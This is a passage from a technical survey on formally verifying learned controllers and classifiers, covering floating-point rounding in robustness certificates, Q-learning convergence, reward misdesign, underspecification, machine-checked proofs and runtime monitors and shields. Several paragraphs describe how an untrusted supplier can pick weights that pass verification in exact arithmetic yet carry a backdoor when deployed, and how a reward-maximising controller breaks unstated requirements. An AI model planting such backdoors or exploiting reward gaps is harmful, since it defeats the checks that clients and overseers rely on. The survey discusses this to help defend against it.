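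The factor α limits how much the layer can enlarge an incoming error, and is close to the layer's spectral norm. The term β covers the new rounding errors, which grow with the size of the numbers in the layer. D starts at zero because the network receives the input exactly. At each layer, the certifier also checks that no result can exceed the largest number the format can hold. The bound is valid for any order of addition, so it avoids the difficulty that Szász and colleagues identified. However, the machine-checked version of the proof covers only one fixed order.

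These worst cases multiply from layer to layer and can greatly exceed the real errors. Before deployment, the developer can tighten the bounds by also running the network in double precision and measuring how far the single-precision results differ. The table shows the percentage of test inputs with a certificate. HIGGS is a particle physics task, and the two EMNIST tasks involve handwritten letters and digits.

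| Network | Rounding ignored | With the rounding bound | With measurements as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

CIFAR-10 loses by far the most because its inputs contain many more numbers than EMNIST's and its certified radius is smaller. The Euclidean norm of a typical input plus the radius is 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST, so rounding errors use up more of the margin on CIFAR-10. The network's size does not explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.2 percentage points.

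The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing for the altered networks at the standard radii. It takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input. ERAN, the only other public tool that Murray could compare with it, accounts for rounding in a way that loses far more certificates. On four of the five networks compared, at most 0.02 per cent of test images were both correctly classified and certified by ERAN in its single-precision mode. In half precision, neither tool certified anything.

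Parts of the repair remain unverified. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the proofs of the theory, which take some standard facts about spectral norms as axioms. But the certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that has not been proved correct. Murray checked that its basic calculations match those of the verified certifier and audited the rest. A bug in the Python program could therefore still produce a false certificate. The bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar were also outside the parts with proofs.

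The theory also assumes that the processor rounds each operation in the standard way. Murray ran the networks with a simple program on an ordinary processor because TensorFlow, a common machine learning library, replaces extremely small numbers with zero in single precision. An extension of the theory, worked out on paper, covers that behaviour. No proof yet covers the combined operations and specialised matrix hardware of modern GPUs. The certifier also handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

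### Verifying the program that runs

A more direct approach is to verify the deployed software instead of a mathematical description of the network. Most verifiers read networks in ONNX, a common file format for exchanging them. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal semantics, an exact mathematical definition of what each operation computes. At the time of their study, its documentation explained convolution, the basic operation of many image classifiers, in a single general sentence. For further details, it refers to external libraries such as PyTorch. Two programs can therefore read the same file and compute different functions, and the format does not define which is correct. A working group has begun preparing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

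Manino and colleagues translated networks into the programming language C, which fixes the order of the operations and the number format. They applied eight general software verifiers, which can analyse programs down to individual bits. The 912 test problems had known answers and ranged from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, a verifier gave the right answer for 11 per cent of the problems, gave a wrong answer for 3 per cent and left the rest undecided. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

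Some of the difficulty comes from functions such as the exponential, whose exact values depend on the mathematical library. Manino and colleagues gave the verifiers explicit code for these functions, but this hardly improved the results. Even a perfect software verifier's proof would apply only to the C program, so the developer would have to run that program rather than a faster GPU version.

### Arithmetic without surprises

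The developer can also change the arithmetic to make it easier to verify. In fixed-point arithmetic, every number is a multiple of a fixed step, such as 0.001. The processor can then add numbers as if they were whole numbers, and the result is exact in any order as long as it stays within range. Multiplication may still require rounding, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues consider this a promising way to obtain proofs that hold for deployed networks. Jia and Rinard similarly propose steps so coarse that rounding the output to the nearest step removes any numerical error. But the network must then work with coarser numbers, and in 2020 Jia and Rinard found little research on training such networks to be robust.

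Deterministic execution keeps floating-point arithmetic but forces the hardware to calculate in the same order every time. A verifier that follows this order, with the same precision and rounding, produces valid bounds for the deployed network. Badash and colleagues note that turning off the variable features of the hardware often makes it much slower. According to Yao and colleagues, developers may also have to give up the chip makers' optimised libraries. A fixed order on one chip also doesn't ensure the same result on another, as with the A100 and the L40S.

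The verifier also needs to know how the chip does arithmetic, which manufacturers document only in part. Badash and colleagues worked this out for three generations of NVIDIA GPUs by feeding them carefully chosen numbers. Their program, Hawkeye, reproduces the GPUs' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, and it matched every bit of the result for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. They built it so that auditors could check whether a cloud provider had run the agreed model. A verifier could use the same information to follow the GPU's order of addition, but it would also need an equally exact description of the network's other operations.

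Yao and colleagues also want to detect dishonest providers, but they accept small differences between computers instead of eliminating them. They measured rounding errors in individual operations on four types of GPU. In transformers, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical worst case. This gap helps explain why so many certificates were lost with worst-case bounds, and why Murray's measurements recovered many of them. But measurements at selected inputs do not prove anything about other inputs. Murray's certificates remain valid because he uses measurements only at the certified input and adds a proved allowance for the rest of the ball.

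### Honest developers and untrusted suppliers

For an honestly trained network in single precision, rounding is a minor problem compared with the other assumptions behind a proof. The speed sensor in the cruise-control example can be wrong by 5 per cent, about a million times as much as a single rounding error. Murray found no false certificate for an ordinary test image at a standard radius. Jia and Rinard found false proofs, but only after adjusting each image's brightness to within about one part in ten million of the verifier's limit. An input would almost never fall that close to the limit by accident. Verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary is a sensible precaution for such a network, though not a strict guarantee.

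This reassurance does not apply to half precision, where each rounding error can be about 8,000 times larger than in single precision. Many machine learning chips are designed mainly for 16-bit or even 8-bit formats because these are faster. Murray's counterexamples in half precision still had radii well below the standard ones, but he did not search for false certificates at standard radii in that format, and his certifier cannot rule them out. Results from complete verifiers need more caution in any format, because these verifiers compute tight bounds that leave little room for rounding error.

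A proof that ignores rounding provides little protection against an untrusted supplier. Jia and Rinard describe a client who accepts a network because a verifier has proved it robust. The supplier can choose weights that make the network robust in exact arithmetic but not when deployed. For the same reason, a sound verifier's proof rules out an undetectable backdoor within the certified radius only if the proof covers the arithmetic of the client's own computers.

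Testing reveals some of these manipulations. The networks of Szász and colleagues fail on nearly every image in the environments that trigger the unwanted behaviour, so the client would notice if the tests used the same chip, library, precision and batch size as the final system. Murray's altered MNIST network would pass such a test, because it loses less than a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy. His certifier protects the client by refusing to certify that network. But a refusal is not evidence of tampering, because the certifier also refuses two thirds of the test images for an honestly trained CIFAR-10 network.

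## The learning algorithm: convergence, objective and choice of model

The proofs in the previous sections take a network's weights as given, so they hold however training produced those weights. Developers need assumptions about training when they want to know in advance that training will produce a good controller, or when the system keeps learning in use. Van Wesel and Goodloe list four such assumptions: the behaviour can be learned from data, the chosen model can represent it, the cost or reward function leads to good behaviour, and training finds the best solution instead of getting stuck in a poorer one. They add that developers usually base these assumptions on observations or measurements, and that bad enough data can make some of them false.

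A system cannot learn a behaviour if its inputs lack the necessary information. Suppose a car at a certain speed needs third gear uphill and fourth gear on the flat, and no sensor measures the slope. If both situations are equally common, no controller can choose correctly more than half the time, however much data its developers collect.

A model may also be too simple. The car in the earlier example needs 0, 10 and 40 metres to stop from 0, 10 and 20 metres per second. The straight line that best fits these three points gives 36.7 metres at 20 metres per second and 56.7 metres at 30, where the car needs 90. More test drives would not help, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed and no straight line can match that.

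Training can fail even when the model is suitable. The model y = ReLU(w·x) copies positive inputs exactly if w = 1. Training adjusts w using the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with w. If w starts at 0.5, training brings it to 1. If w starts at −1, the output is zero for every positive x and stays zero after any small change in w, so the gradient is zero and w never changes.

### Q-learning and its convergence theorem

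For some algorithms, mathematicians have proved that training reaches the best solution. The best-known example in reinforcement learning is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989 and which van Wesel and Goodloe use for their gearbox controller. The learner keeps a table with an entry q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, gives the modern form of the update. After the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry:

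q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max q(s′, b) − q(s, a)),

where the maximum is over all actions b. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and the step size α determines how far the entry moves. Suppose the entry for shifting up is 10, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 20 and γ is 0.9. The new estimate is 1 + 0.9 · 20 = 19. With α = 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way from 10 to 19, to 10.9.

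The convergence theorem has five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The environment is Markov, which means that the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and do not change over time.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The learner takes every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair of state and action, the step sizes on successive visits add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

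Under these conditions, the table converges with probability 1 to the correct values for the best policy. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

Discounting makes the errors shrink. If every entry is wrong by at most 10, the best entry in the next state is also wrong by at most 10, and discounting by 0.9 reduces this to 9. Once the learner has updated every entry often enough, the largest error is at most about 9, and further updates reduce this limit to about 8.1 and so on towards zero.

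The step-size condition handles the randomness in the rewards and next states that follow an action. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy it. A constant step of 0.1 does not, because the squares add up to infinity, and the entry keeps fluctuating. If the individual estimates vary independently around a fixed value, the entry's standard deviation settles at about 23 per cent of theirs. Steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on also fail the condition, because they shrink so quickly that their sum is only 1, and about 29 per cent of the initial error remains permanently.

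### The gearbox against the conditions

The gearbox controller's state consists of the speed in whole metres per second, the engine speed in steps of 500 revolutions per minute, and the gear. It can shift up, shift down or stay in gear. With speeds up to 30 metres per second, engine speeds from 1,000 to 6,000 and five gears, the table has at most 31 × 11 × 5 × 3 = 5,115 entries, so the finiteness condition holds.

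Rounding makes the table finite, but it also breaks the Markov condition. Engine speeds of 2,010 and 2,490 belong to the same state, yet a slight acceleration takes only the second into the next higher state. What happens next therefore depends on the exact engine speed, which the table doesn't record. The table also omits the slope, which matters because the car gains speed more slowly uphill.

The reward also violates the condition. The controller receives a large reward, divided by the time taken, for reaching 30 metres per second, and a large penalty if it has not reached that speed after 40 seconds. The reward for arriving after 15 seconds is therefore twice the reward for arriving after 30, although the state and action may be identical. The values in the table may still converge, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they converge to the right ones. Adding the elapsed time in whole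 seconds to the state would fix this, but the table would then need about 200,000 entries instead of 5,115.

Training has to end, so it cannot meet the requirement to try everything infinitely often. Even approximating that requirement is expensive in a real car. The controller receives a penalty for actions that would break the gearbox, such as shifting down at high engine speed, and learning those entries accurately would mean breaking many gearboxes. Developers can use a simulator instead, but the theorem then applies to the simulated car.

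A controller that keeps learning in use must also adapt when its environment changes, for example as the clutch wears. With steps of 1/t, the 10,000th update of an entry moves it by only 0.01% of the difference between its current value and the new target. A constant step size would let the controller adapt, but would violate the step-size condition for convergence.

Van Wesel and Goodloe recognize that the guarantee might not hold in practice. They require convergence for their gearbox and cite the proof for Q-learning, but still list convergence among their assumptions. They also require a bound on how quickly the controller converges. The theorem in this form provides no such bound, so it does not limit the error in the table when training stops.

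### Learning that diverges

A table is impractical when the state is a camera image, because almost no image occurs twice. Developers instead use a function with adjustable weights, often a neural network, to estimate the values. Changing a weight to correct the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, and the convergence proof for tables no longer applies.

In 1997, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published a very small example in which learning fails. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain it as follows. There are two states, and the estimated values are w for the first and 2w for the second, with a single weight w. All rewards are zero, so w = 0 is exactly right. Suppose the learner updates only the first state, from which the system moves to the second. The new estimate for the first state is γ · 2w, and the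 update is

w ← w + α(2γw − w) = w · (1 + α(2γ − 1)).

If γ is greater than ½, every update moves w further from zero. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, and a weight that starts at 1 exceeds 2,000 after 100 updates. If the learner instead updates each state as often as the system visits it, the second state gets several updates for each update of the first, and w converges to zero.

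Sutton and Barto call the combination behind this failure the deadly triad. It consists of function approximation (one weight affects the estimates for several states), bootstrapping (the learner uses its own estimates as targets) and off-policy learning (the learner's data come from a different policy than the one it is learning about). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that deep Q-learning has all three. On-policy learning is guaranteed to converge when the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features and the learner evaluates a fixed policy, but *Learning to Play* (2026) refers to an example of divergence even with on-policy learning. With bootstrapping, every correction to the estimates also moves the targets. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the underlying cause of divergence is that bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise any fixed objective.

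Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often this happens with neural networks. They trained variants of deep Q-learning on 57 Atari video games, with 336 combinations of settings per game and three runs of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. In 61 per cent of the runs with the plain Q-learning update, at least one estimate exceeded this limit. Estimates often rose above a million before returning to a plausible size, but none grew without bound. Taking the targets from a separate, rarely updated copy of the network made learning much more stable, although in the two-state example this only slows the divergence. Larger networks were less stable, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

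These results suggest that unbounded divergence is uncommon in practice, but they are measurements on games, not a proof. Some methods do have convergence proofs. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) names gradient and emphatic temporal difference learning as the two most important of these for evaluating a policy from off-policy data. Its analysis assumes that the data-collecting policy can reach every state from every other state and that the step sizes shrink in a prescribed way. Van Hasselt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that such methods mostly did not extend to neural networks and that few practitioners used them.

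### The best policy for the stated reward

Even when every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only the best policy for the reward the developers wrote. Van Wesel and Goodloe require that the gearbox does not shift up or down twice in immediate succession and does not shift too quickly, but their reward has no term for either requirement. Suppose the reward is 1,000 divided by the number of seconds taken to reach 30 metres per second. Taking 20 seconds gives a reward of 50, and taking 19 gives 52.6. If a double shift saves that second, the best policy includes it, and a learner that converges to that policy will violate the first requirement.

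A penalty alone would not be enough to prevent double shifts, because the state doesn't include the previous action and the controller can't tell whether it has just shifted. Even if the developers add the previous action to the state, a penalty of 2 would leave the double shift as the best choice, because it gains 2.6. A reward can discourage bad actions but can't forbid them, which is one reason why van Wesel and Goodloe plan separate checks on the controller's actions.

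Driving on public roads makes the problem harder because developers have to express progress, comfort and collisions on a single scale. If the reward is 1 for every 10 metres travelled and −1,000 for every crash, with no discounting, a car that crashes every 11 kilometres earns a net 100 points over that distance. It therefore scores higher than a car that stays parked.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight simple sanity checks for reward functions. They applied the checks to published research on reinforcement learning for driving and found flaws in nearly all of the reward functions. They suspect that the same flaws may be widespread in other fields. The 

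systems were research prototypes, but experts had designed their rewards.

A verifier can catch some of these errors because it checks the trained network against the specification, not the reward. However, it can only check requirements that someone has included in the specification. If the developers left the same requirement out of both the reward and the specification, training and verification can both succeed and the system will still behave badly.

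### Equally accurate models that behave differently

In supervised learning, the objective is usually to make few errors on the training data, and many sets of weights may achieve this equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with similar accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. The model the developer gets depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed for the initial weights.

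For example, suppose a model estimates a car's speed as w₁ times the reading of a wheel sensor plus w₂ times a satellite reading. Both sensors were accurate throughout the training data, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Because the two inputs are always equal, training changes both weights by the same amount.

| Initial weights | Final weights | Estimate at 20 m/s, both sensors working | Satellite reading is 0 | Wheel reading is 0 |
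|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 and −0.4 | 1.1 and −0.1 | 20 | 22 | −2 |

Both models make no errors on any i.i.d. test set, so Hoeffding's inequality gives them the same guarantee. Their predictions differ only after a sensor fails, which never happened in the data.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained copies of each system that differed only in arbitrary choices, then compared them on stress tests, which each examine one kind of behaviour. Some tests compare accuracy between groups of cases, some use data from a shifted distribution, and others change a single input and check whether the output changes as it should. In all the applications, copies with equivalent ordinary accuracy performed differently on stress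 tests.

This variation distinguishes underspecification from failures caused by a misleading dataset. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so a model that did not use them would have scored worse, and every accurate copy would tend to have the same fault. With an underspecified procedure, some copies may be sound and others faulty, and the ordinary test cannot show which are which.

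In later experiments on silent data corruption, faulty computers changed the weights of language models but usually not their performance, so the computer is another arbitrary influence on the model.

A retrained copy therefore needs its own proof, just as an updated online learner does, even if the code, the data and the test score are the same. But a specification can distinguish between models that the test set cannot. If it requires the speed estimate to stay within 15 per cent of the wheel reading when the satellite reading is zero, the first model in the table fails and the second passes. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every behaviour that ordinary accuracy does not guarantee, and their results suggest that enforcing such behaviour need not reduce accuracy.

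### Machine-checked proofs about learning

Urban and Miné (2021) found in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that most formal methods dealt with trained networks, and described training and data preparation as critical but often neglected. Researchers have since proved more theorems about learning algorithms in proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, which check every step of a proof.

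Machine-checking convergence proofs is of practical use in reinforcement learning because published proofs have contained serious errors. Zhang mentions a peer-reviewed paper from 2012 whose erratum withdrew a major result, and a well-known textbook whose second edition fixed a major gap in the first. Earlier machine-checked work covered related results. *CertRL* (2020) proved in Coq that value and policy iteration converge, but these methods calculate a policy from known probabilities instead of learning it from experience. *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022) proved a general theorem that can serve as a basis for some versions of Q-learning.

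Zhang's Lean proof was the first to cover the convergence of Q-learning itself with samples from a Markov chain, where each state depends on the one before. Its conditions are narrower than those of the classical theorem:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The learner collects its data with a fixed policy, under which every pair of state and action can be reached from every other and the visits do not follow a rigid cycle.
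- The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1.

The limit of 2/3 comes from the method of proof. For independent samples, Zhang's proof allows any step sizes satisfying the usual condition. The requirement of a fixed policy matters more, because the gearbox controller mostly chooses the action that currently has the highest entry, so its policy changes as it learns. Zhang expects that extending the framework to such learners will require major changes.

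The theorem also doesn't cover a running program. Zhang defines the algorithm over exact real numbers, and Lean marks the central definitions as "noncomputable", which means it cannot turn them into executable code. A programmer who writes Q-learning in Python could make a mistake in the update rule without contradicting the proof.

Some machine-checked proofs rely on unchecked assumptions. *Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses a learner that repeatedly chooses which material to examine next. Its Lean proof gives an upper bound on how much the learner loses in total compared with always making the best choice. The proof has no unfinished steps, but it relies on 12 axioms, standard facts about matrices that Lean's mathematical library did not yet contain. These axioms are probably harmless, but Lean has not checked them.

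Such proofs are taking less work to produce. Zhang needed three months of part-time work, starting with no knowledge of Lean and using language models for help, and judged in November 2025 that the models could not have done the project alone. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) describes AutoOPT, an automated system that wrote a 7,384-line Lean proof that a new optimisation method converges. Lean's checker accepted the proof in 155 seconds. *AI4SLT* (2026) extends Lean to the theory behind bounds on a model's true error. Zhang's main reservation was about translating theorems into formal statements. A proof checker cannot remove that concern, because it confirms only that a statement follows from its assumptions, not that it is the statement the developers need.

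Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024), in *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, verified a planning algorithm in Isabelle, refined it step by step into executable form, and exported it to the programming language Scala. About two thirds of the 20,000 lines concern this last part. An unverified program solves the intermediate optimisation problems, but verified code checks each solution and rejects wrong ones. All calculations use exact fractions.

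The test case was a ring of up to 19 computers, each working or broken, in which an operator can restart one machine at a time. The largest ring has 2^19, or about half a million, states and 20 actions, and the program took 92 seconds. When the program converges, it reports an error from which the user can calculate how far its estimates are from the best achievable values. At the discount factor of 0.9 used in the tests, that distance is at most 18 times the reported error. For larger rings, the solver could not find an exact solution. The algorithm needs all the probabilities in advance, so the guarantee depends on that model of the environment.

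In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) proved in Lean that backpropagation, the standard method of calculating gradients in neural networks, gives the correct result. The theorem applies to exact real numbers and assumes that the derivative rule for each basic operation is correct. It needs extra conditions for functions with a corner, such as ReLU at zero. TorchLean can also run training, either with a precise model of single-precision arithmetic or with fast GPU routines. In one test, refining a small controller took 1,212 seconds with the precise model and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. The proof does not cover the GPU routines, and George and colleagues state that they assume these routines match the mathematical definitions.

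Training can fail even when the gradient is correct. If the model y = ReLU(w·x) starts at w = −1 and all the training inputs are positive, backpropagation correctly returns a gradient of zero and the weight never changes.

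## How assumptions fail together, and what can be checked during operation

Successful training depends on the data, the data depend on the sensors, and the sensors depend on the weather. Van Wesel and Goodloe therefore order their four classes of assumptions as environment, platform, data and algorithm. An assumption in one class can depend on assumptions in any earlier class, so one violation can spread through all four.

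Suppose a car has a gearbox controller that keeps learning during use and a speed sensor that is accurate to within 5 per cent down to −20 °C. One night the temperature falls to −30 °C.

- **Environment:** The temperature is outside the range that the engineers assumed.
- **Platform:** The sensor reads 8 per cent low, so it no longer has its stated accuracy.
- **Data:** The controller records 27.6 metres per second when the car is doing 30. Its new samples follow a different distribution from the old ones.
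- **Algorithm:** The controller gets its reward for reaching 30 metres per second only at a true speed of 32.6. It updates its table as if the car had become slower.

By noon the sensor is accurate again, and a check of the temperature or the sensor would find nothing wrong. But the table still contains the changes made overnight. If the developers had disabled the controller's learning before deployment, the effect would have ended when the cold did.

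*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of the field, also traces changes in the data to the platform and the environment. Its examples include worn camera mountings that vibrate, more fog than the designers expected, and a program that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit.

Violations can also spread in the opposite direction. For example, a fault in the control algorithm can make it shift down at high engine speed and break the gearbox, which violates a platform assumption. The order helps engineers decide what else to check after a violation, but it does not cover every way violations can spread.

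### What a proof contributes to a risk estimate

Let A be the statement that all the assumptions hold, and H the event that harm occurs. Harm can occur while A is true or while A is false, so

P(H) = P(H and A) + P(H and not A).

If a proof shows that harm is impossible under A, the first term is zero. The second term cannot exceed the probability that A is false, which gives

P(H) ≤ P(not A).

A is false if any assumption fails, so the probability that A is false is at most the sum of the assumptions' failure probabilities. If five assumptions each have a 1 in 10,000 probability of failing per hour, the probability of harm is therefore at most 5 in 10,000 per hour.

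If the five assumptions fail independently, the chance of all five failing in the same hour is the product of their failure probabilities, 1 in 10²⁰. But one failure may be enough to cause harm, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one fails. Multiplying the probabilities that the assumptions hold gives 0.9999⁵, which leaves a failure probability of almost exactly 5 in 10,000, but this calculation also requires independence. Adding the five failure probabilities gives 5 in 10,000 without requiring independence. The sum never underestimates the chance of at least one failure, though it can overestimate it. If the five assumptions always failed together, for example because of the cold, the true figure would be 1 in 10,000.

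The bound would fall to one in a billion if each of the five assumptions failed at most once in 5 billion hours, but that rate is too low for testing to show. Some assumptions don't have a failure rate. A specification, for example, is right or wrong from the first day. If its developers think there is a 1 per cent chance that it is wrong, the bound for any given hour is at least 1 per cent, however reliable the sensors are.

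The true risk may be much lower than the bound, because many violations do no harm. If only one in 100 caused harm, the risk would be 5 in a million. The proof doesn't establish what share of violations cause harm, so developers have to estimate it from tests or reduce it by adding components that detect and respond to violations.

### The gearbox, requirement by requirement

The automatic gearbox in the memorandum shows which assumptions a machine can check for itself. Its controller uses the vehicle speed, the engine speed and the current gear to decide whether to shift up, shift down or stay in gear. Van Wesel and Goodloe assume that the engine and gearbox work and that the engine can handle 1,000 to 6,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), in addition to the assumptions about forward driving on slopes of at most 20 per cent, accurate sensors, the data and convergence.

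They list these assumptions separately from the eight requirements. A runtime monitor is a component that checks, while the system runs, whether a requirement or an assumption still holds. The table connects the assumptions to the requirements for a car whose runtime monitor checks each command before the gearbox carries it out.

| Requirement | Main assumptions behind the check | Can the car measure them? |
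|---|---|---|
| No downshift in first gear and no upshift in fifth | The gear reading is correct | Yes, by comparing engine speed with road speed |
| Engine speed at most 6,000 rpm | The sensors are accurate, the gearbox works, the slope is within the limit, and the prediction of the next engine speed is right | The slope, yes. Sensor accuracy, only with a second sensor. The prediction, only after the shift |
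| Engine speed at least 1,000 rpm, except in first gear | The same, and the car is moving forwards | The same, and the direction of travel, yes |
| No two shifts in a row, and a minimum time between shifts | The monitor's record of past commands is correct | Yes |
| Learning converges, at a bounded rate | The conditions of the convergence theorem hold | No. The rewards give only an estimate |

Only the last row depends on how the controller learns. All the checks that use sensors also assume that nobody has tampered with them.

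The monitor is especially important while the controller explores. Suppose the controller chooses a random action 10 per cent of the time. One random action in three is a downshift, so it attempts a forbidden downshift in 1/10 × 1/3 = 1/30 of its steps in first gear. Inspecting the learned table would not reveal this, because the downshift may be correctly ranked there as the worst action. Van Wesel and Goodloe suggest intercepting the command and making the controller choose again, though they note that this ties the controller closely to the monitor.

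To enforce the engine speed limit of 6,000 rpm, the monitor has to predict the speed after a shift. Suppose a shift from third to second gear multiplies the engine speed by 1.5. The true speed before the shift must then be at most 4,000 rpm. Because the sensor can read 5 per cent low, the monitor has to block the downshift at any reading above 3,800. If no formula for the car is available, the controller can learn a model of it during training. For this case, the memorandum proposes a weaker requirement, such as a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 of exceeding 6,000 rpm. If that probability applies to each shift, a car that shifts 500 times a day could still exceed 6,000 rpm about once in 200 days. The check also assumes that the training conditions resemble those on the road.

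Van Wesel and Goodloe expect environmental assumptions to be the easiest to monitor, and they propose using an accelerometer to measure the slope. But an accelerometer gives the same reading in a car parked on a 20 per cent slope as in one accelerating at 1.9 metres per second squared on a flat road. The monitor needs the speed sensor to tell them apart. Checking the environmental assumption therefore depends on a platform assumption about the sensor, and both could fail at once in the cold.

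### Shields: blocking an action before it is too late

Checking one command at a time is not always enough, because an allowed action can lead to a state in which every further action breaks a rule. Suppose the controller must keep the engine at or above 1,000 rpm and wait three seconds between shifts, and hard braking in second gear lowers the engine speed by 300 rpm each second. If the controller shifts from first to second gear and the driver then brakes hard, the engine loses 900 rpm before the controller may shift back. The upshift is therefore safe only if it leaves the engine at 1,900 rpm or more. If it leaves the engine at 1,500 rpm, the controller would have to either shift back too soon or let the engine fall below 1,000 rpm.

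A shield is an action filter that takes such consequences into account. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that keeps the system within the rules forever, whatever the environment does. When the number of states is finite, a program can find the safe ones. It starts with all states that break no rule, removes any state where every available action could lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to keep the system inside this set.

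*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places for a shield. It can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the learner choose freely and replace only unsafe actions. Either way, the designers need a model of the environment that is accurate in everything relevant to safety. The model in the gearbox example includes the figure of 300 rpm per second. If a driver can brake harder than that, the calculated set contains unsafe states and the shield will allow an upshift it should block.

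*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates building shields for small simulated worlds, in which an agent has to avoid lava on slippery ground or escape a pursuer. A single command translates the simulated world into a mathematical model, and another program computes the shield once, before training starts. The calculation assumes the pursuer behaves in the worst possible way. The translation is possible because the program that runs the simulation already contains all the rules of that world, but nobody has such a program for a real road.

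A shield used in training usually has to stay in place afterwards. The learner never takes the blocked actions, so their entries in its table keep their arbitrary starting values. If the developers remove the shield, the controller may choose one of these actions because its entry is the highest.

### Alarms and fallback controllers

After some violations, the learned controller can no longer be relied on to act safely, because its inputs are wrong or its proof no longer applies. A monitor can then switch control to a simpler fallback controller that brings the machine to a safe condition, for instance by braking to a stop. This adds the assumptions that the monitor raises the alarm in time and that the fallback controller is safe.

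In the cruise-control example, a car that approaches another at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop approaching. If the monitor takes half a second to react, it has to start reacting when the gap is 15 metres. Waiting for more readings would make its decision more reliable but use up more of the gap. The fallback also depends on the road's grip, so ice that invalidates the controller's proof also lengthens the fallback's braking distance.

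With a monitor and a fallback, harm can occur in three ways, and the bound becomes

P(H) ≤ P(violation without a timely alarm) + P(violation with an alarm, but the fallback fails) + P(false alarm, and the fallback causes harm).

Suppose violations occur 5 times in 10,000 hours, the monitor misses 17 per cent of them, and the fallback causes harm once in 1,000 uses, perhaps because another car runs into the stopping vehicle. Missed violations then contribute 0.85 per 10,000 hours to the bound on harm, and fallback failures after correct alarms contribute almost nothing. One false alarm every ten hours adds 1 per 10,000 hours, bringing the total to about 1.9, well below the original 5. But one false alarm per hour would raise the total to about 11, and the bound would be lower without the monitor.

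A monitor can report how likely it is that an assumption still holds, instead of giving a yes-or-no alarm. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, tested this on a car that has to get up a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, both with verified neural network controllers. They built monitors for two assumptions in each system and multiplied the two confidences. Multiplying is legitimate here because each factor is the probability that an assumption holds. It treats the assumptions as independent, which was roughly true in both systems but might not be if violations had a common cause.

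The combined confidence predicted safety better than either monitor alone. Given one safe and one unsafe run, it ranked the safe one higher 78 per cent of the time for the car and 82 per cent for the underwater vehicle. But when Ruchkin and colleagues sorted the results into ten bands of confidence, the confidence in the worst band was about 18 percentage points higher than the true rate of safe runs in both systems. A reported confidence of 90 per cent could therefore mean that only 72 per cent of runs were safe. Such a monitor can warn of trouble, but it can't confirm that an assumption fails only once in 10,000 hours.

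### Monitoring a network that looks at images

Where no rule can show that an output is wrong, monitors must look for indirect signs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three such monitors for a network that finds the runway in images of a landing approach. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain. The second measures four properties of the image, such as brightness, and rejects values that were rare in the training data. The third examines numbers inside the network and rejects patterns unlike those that accompanied correct detections.

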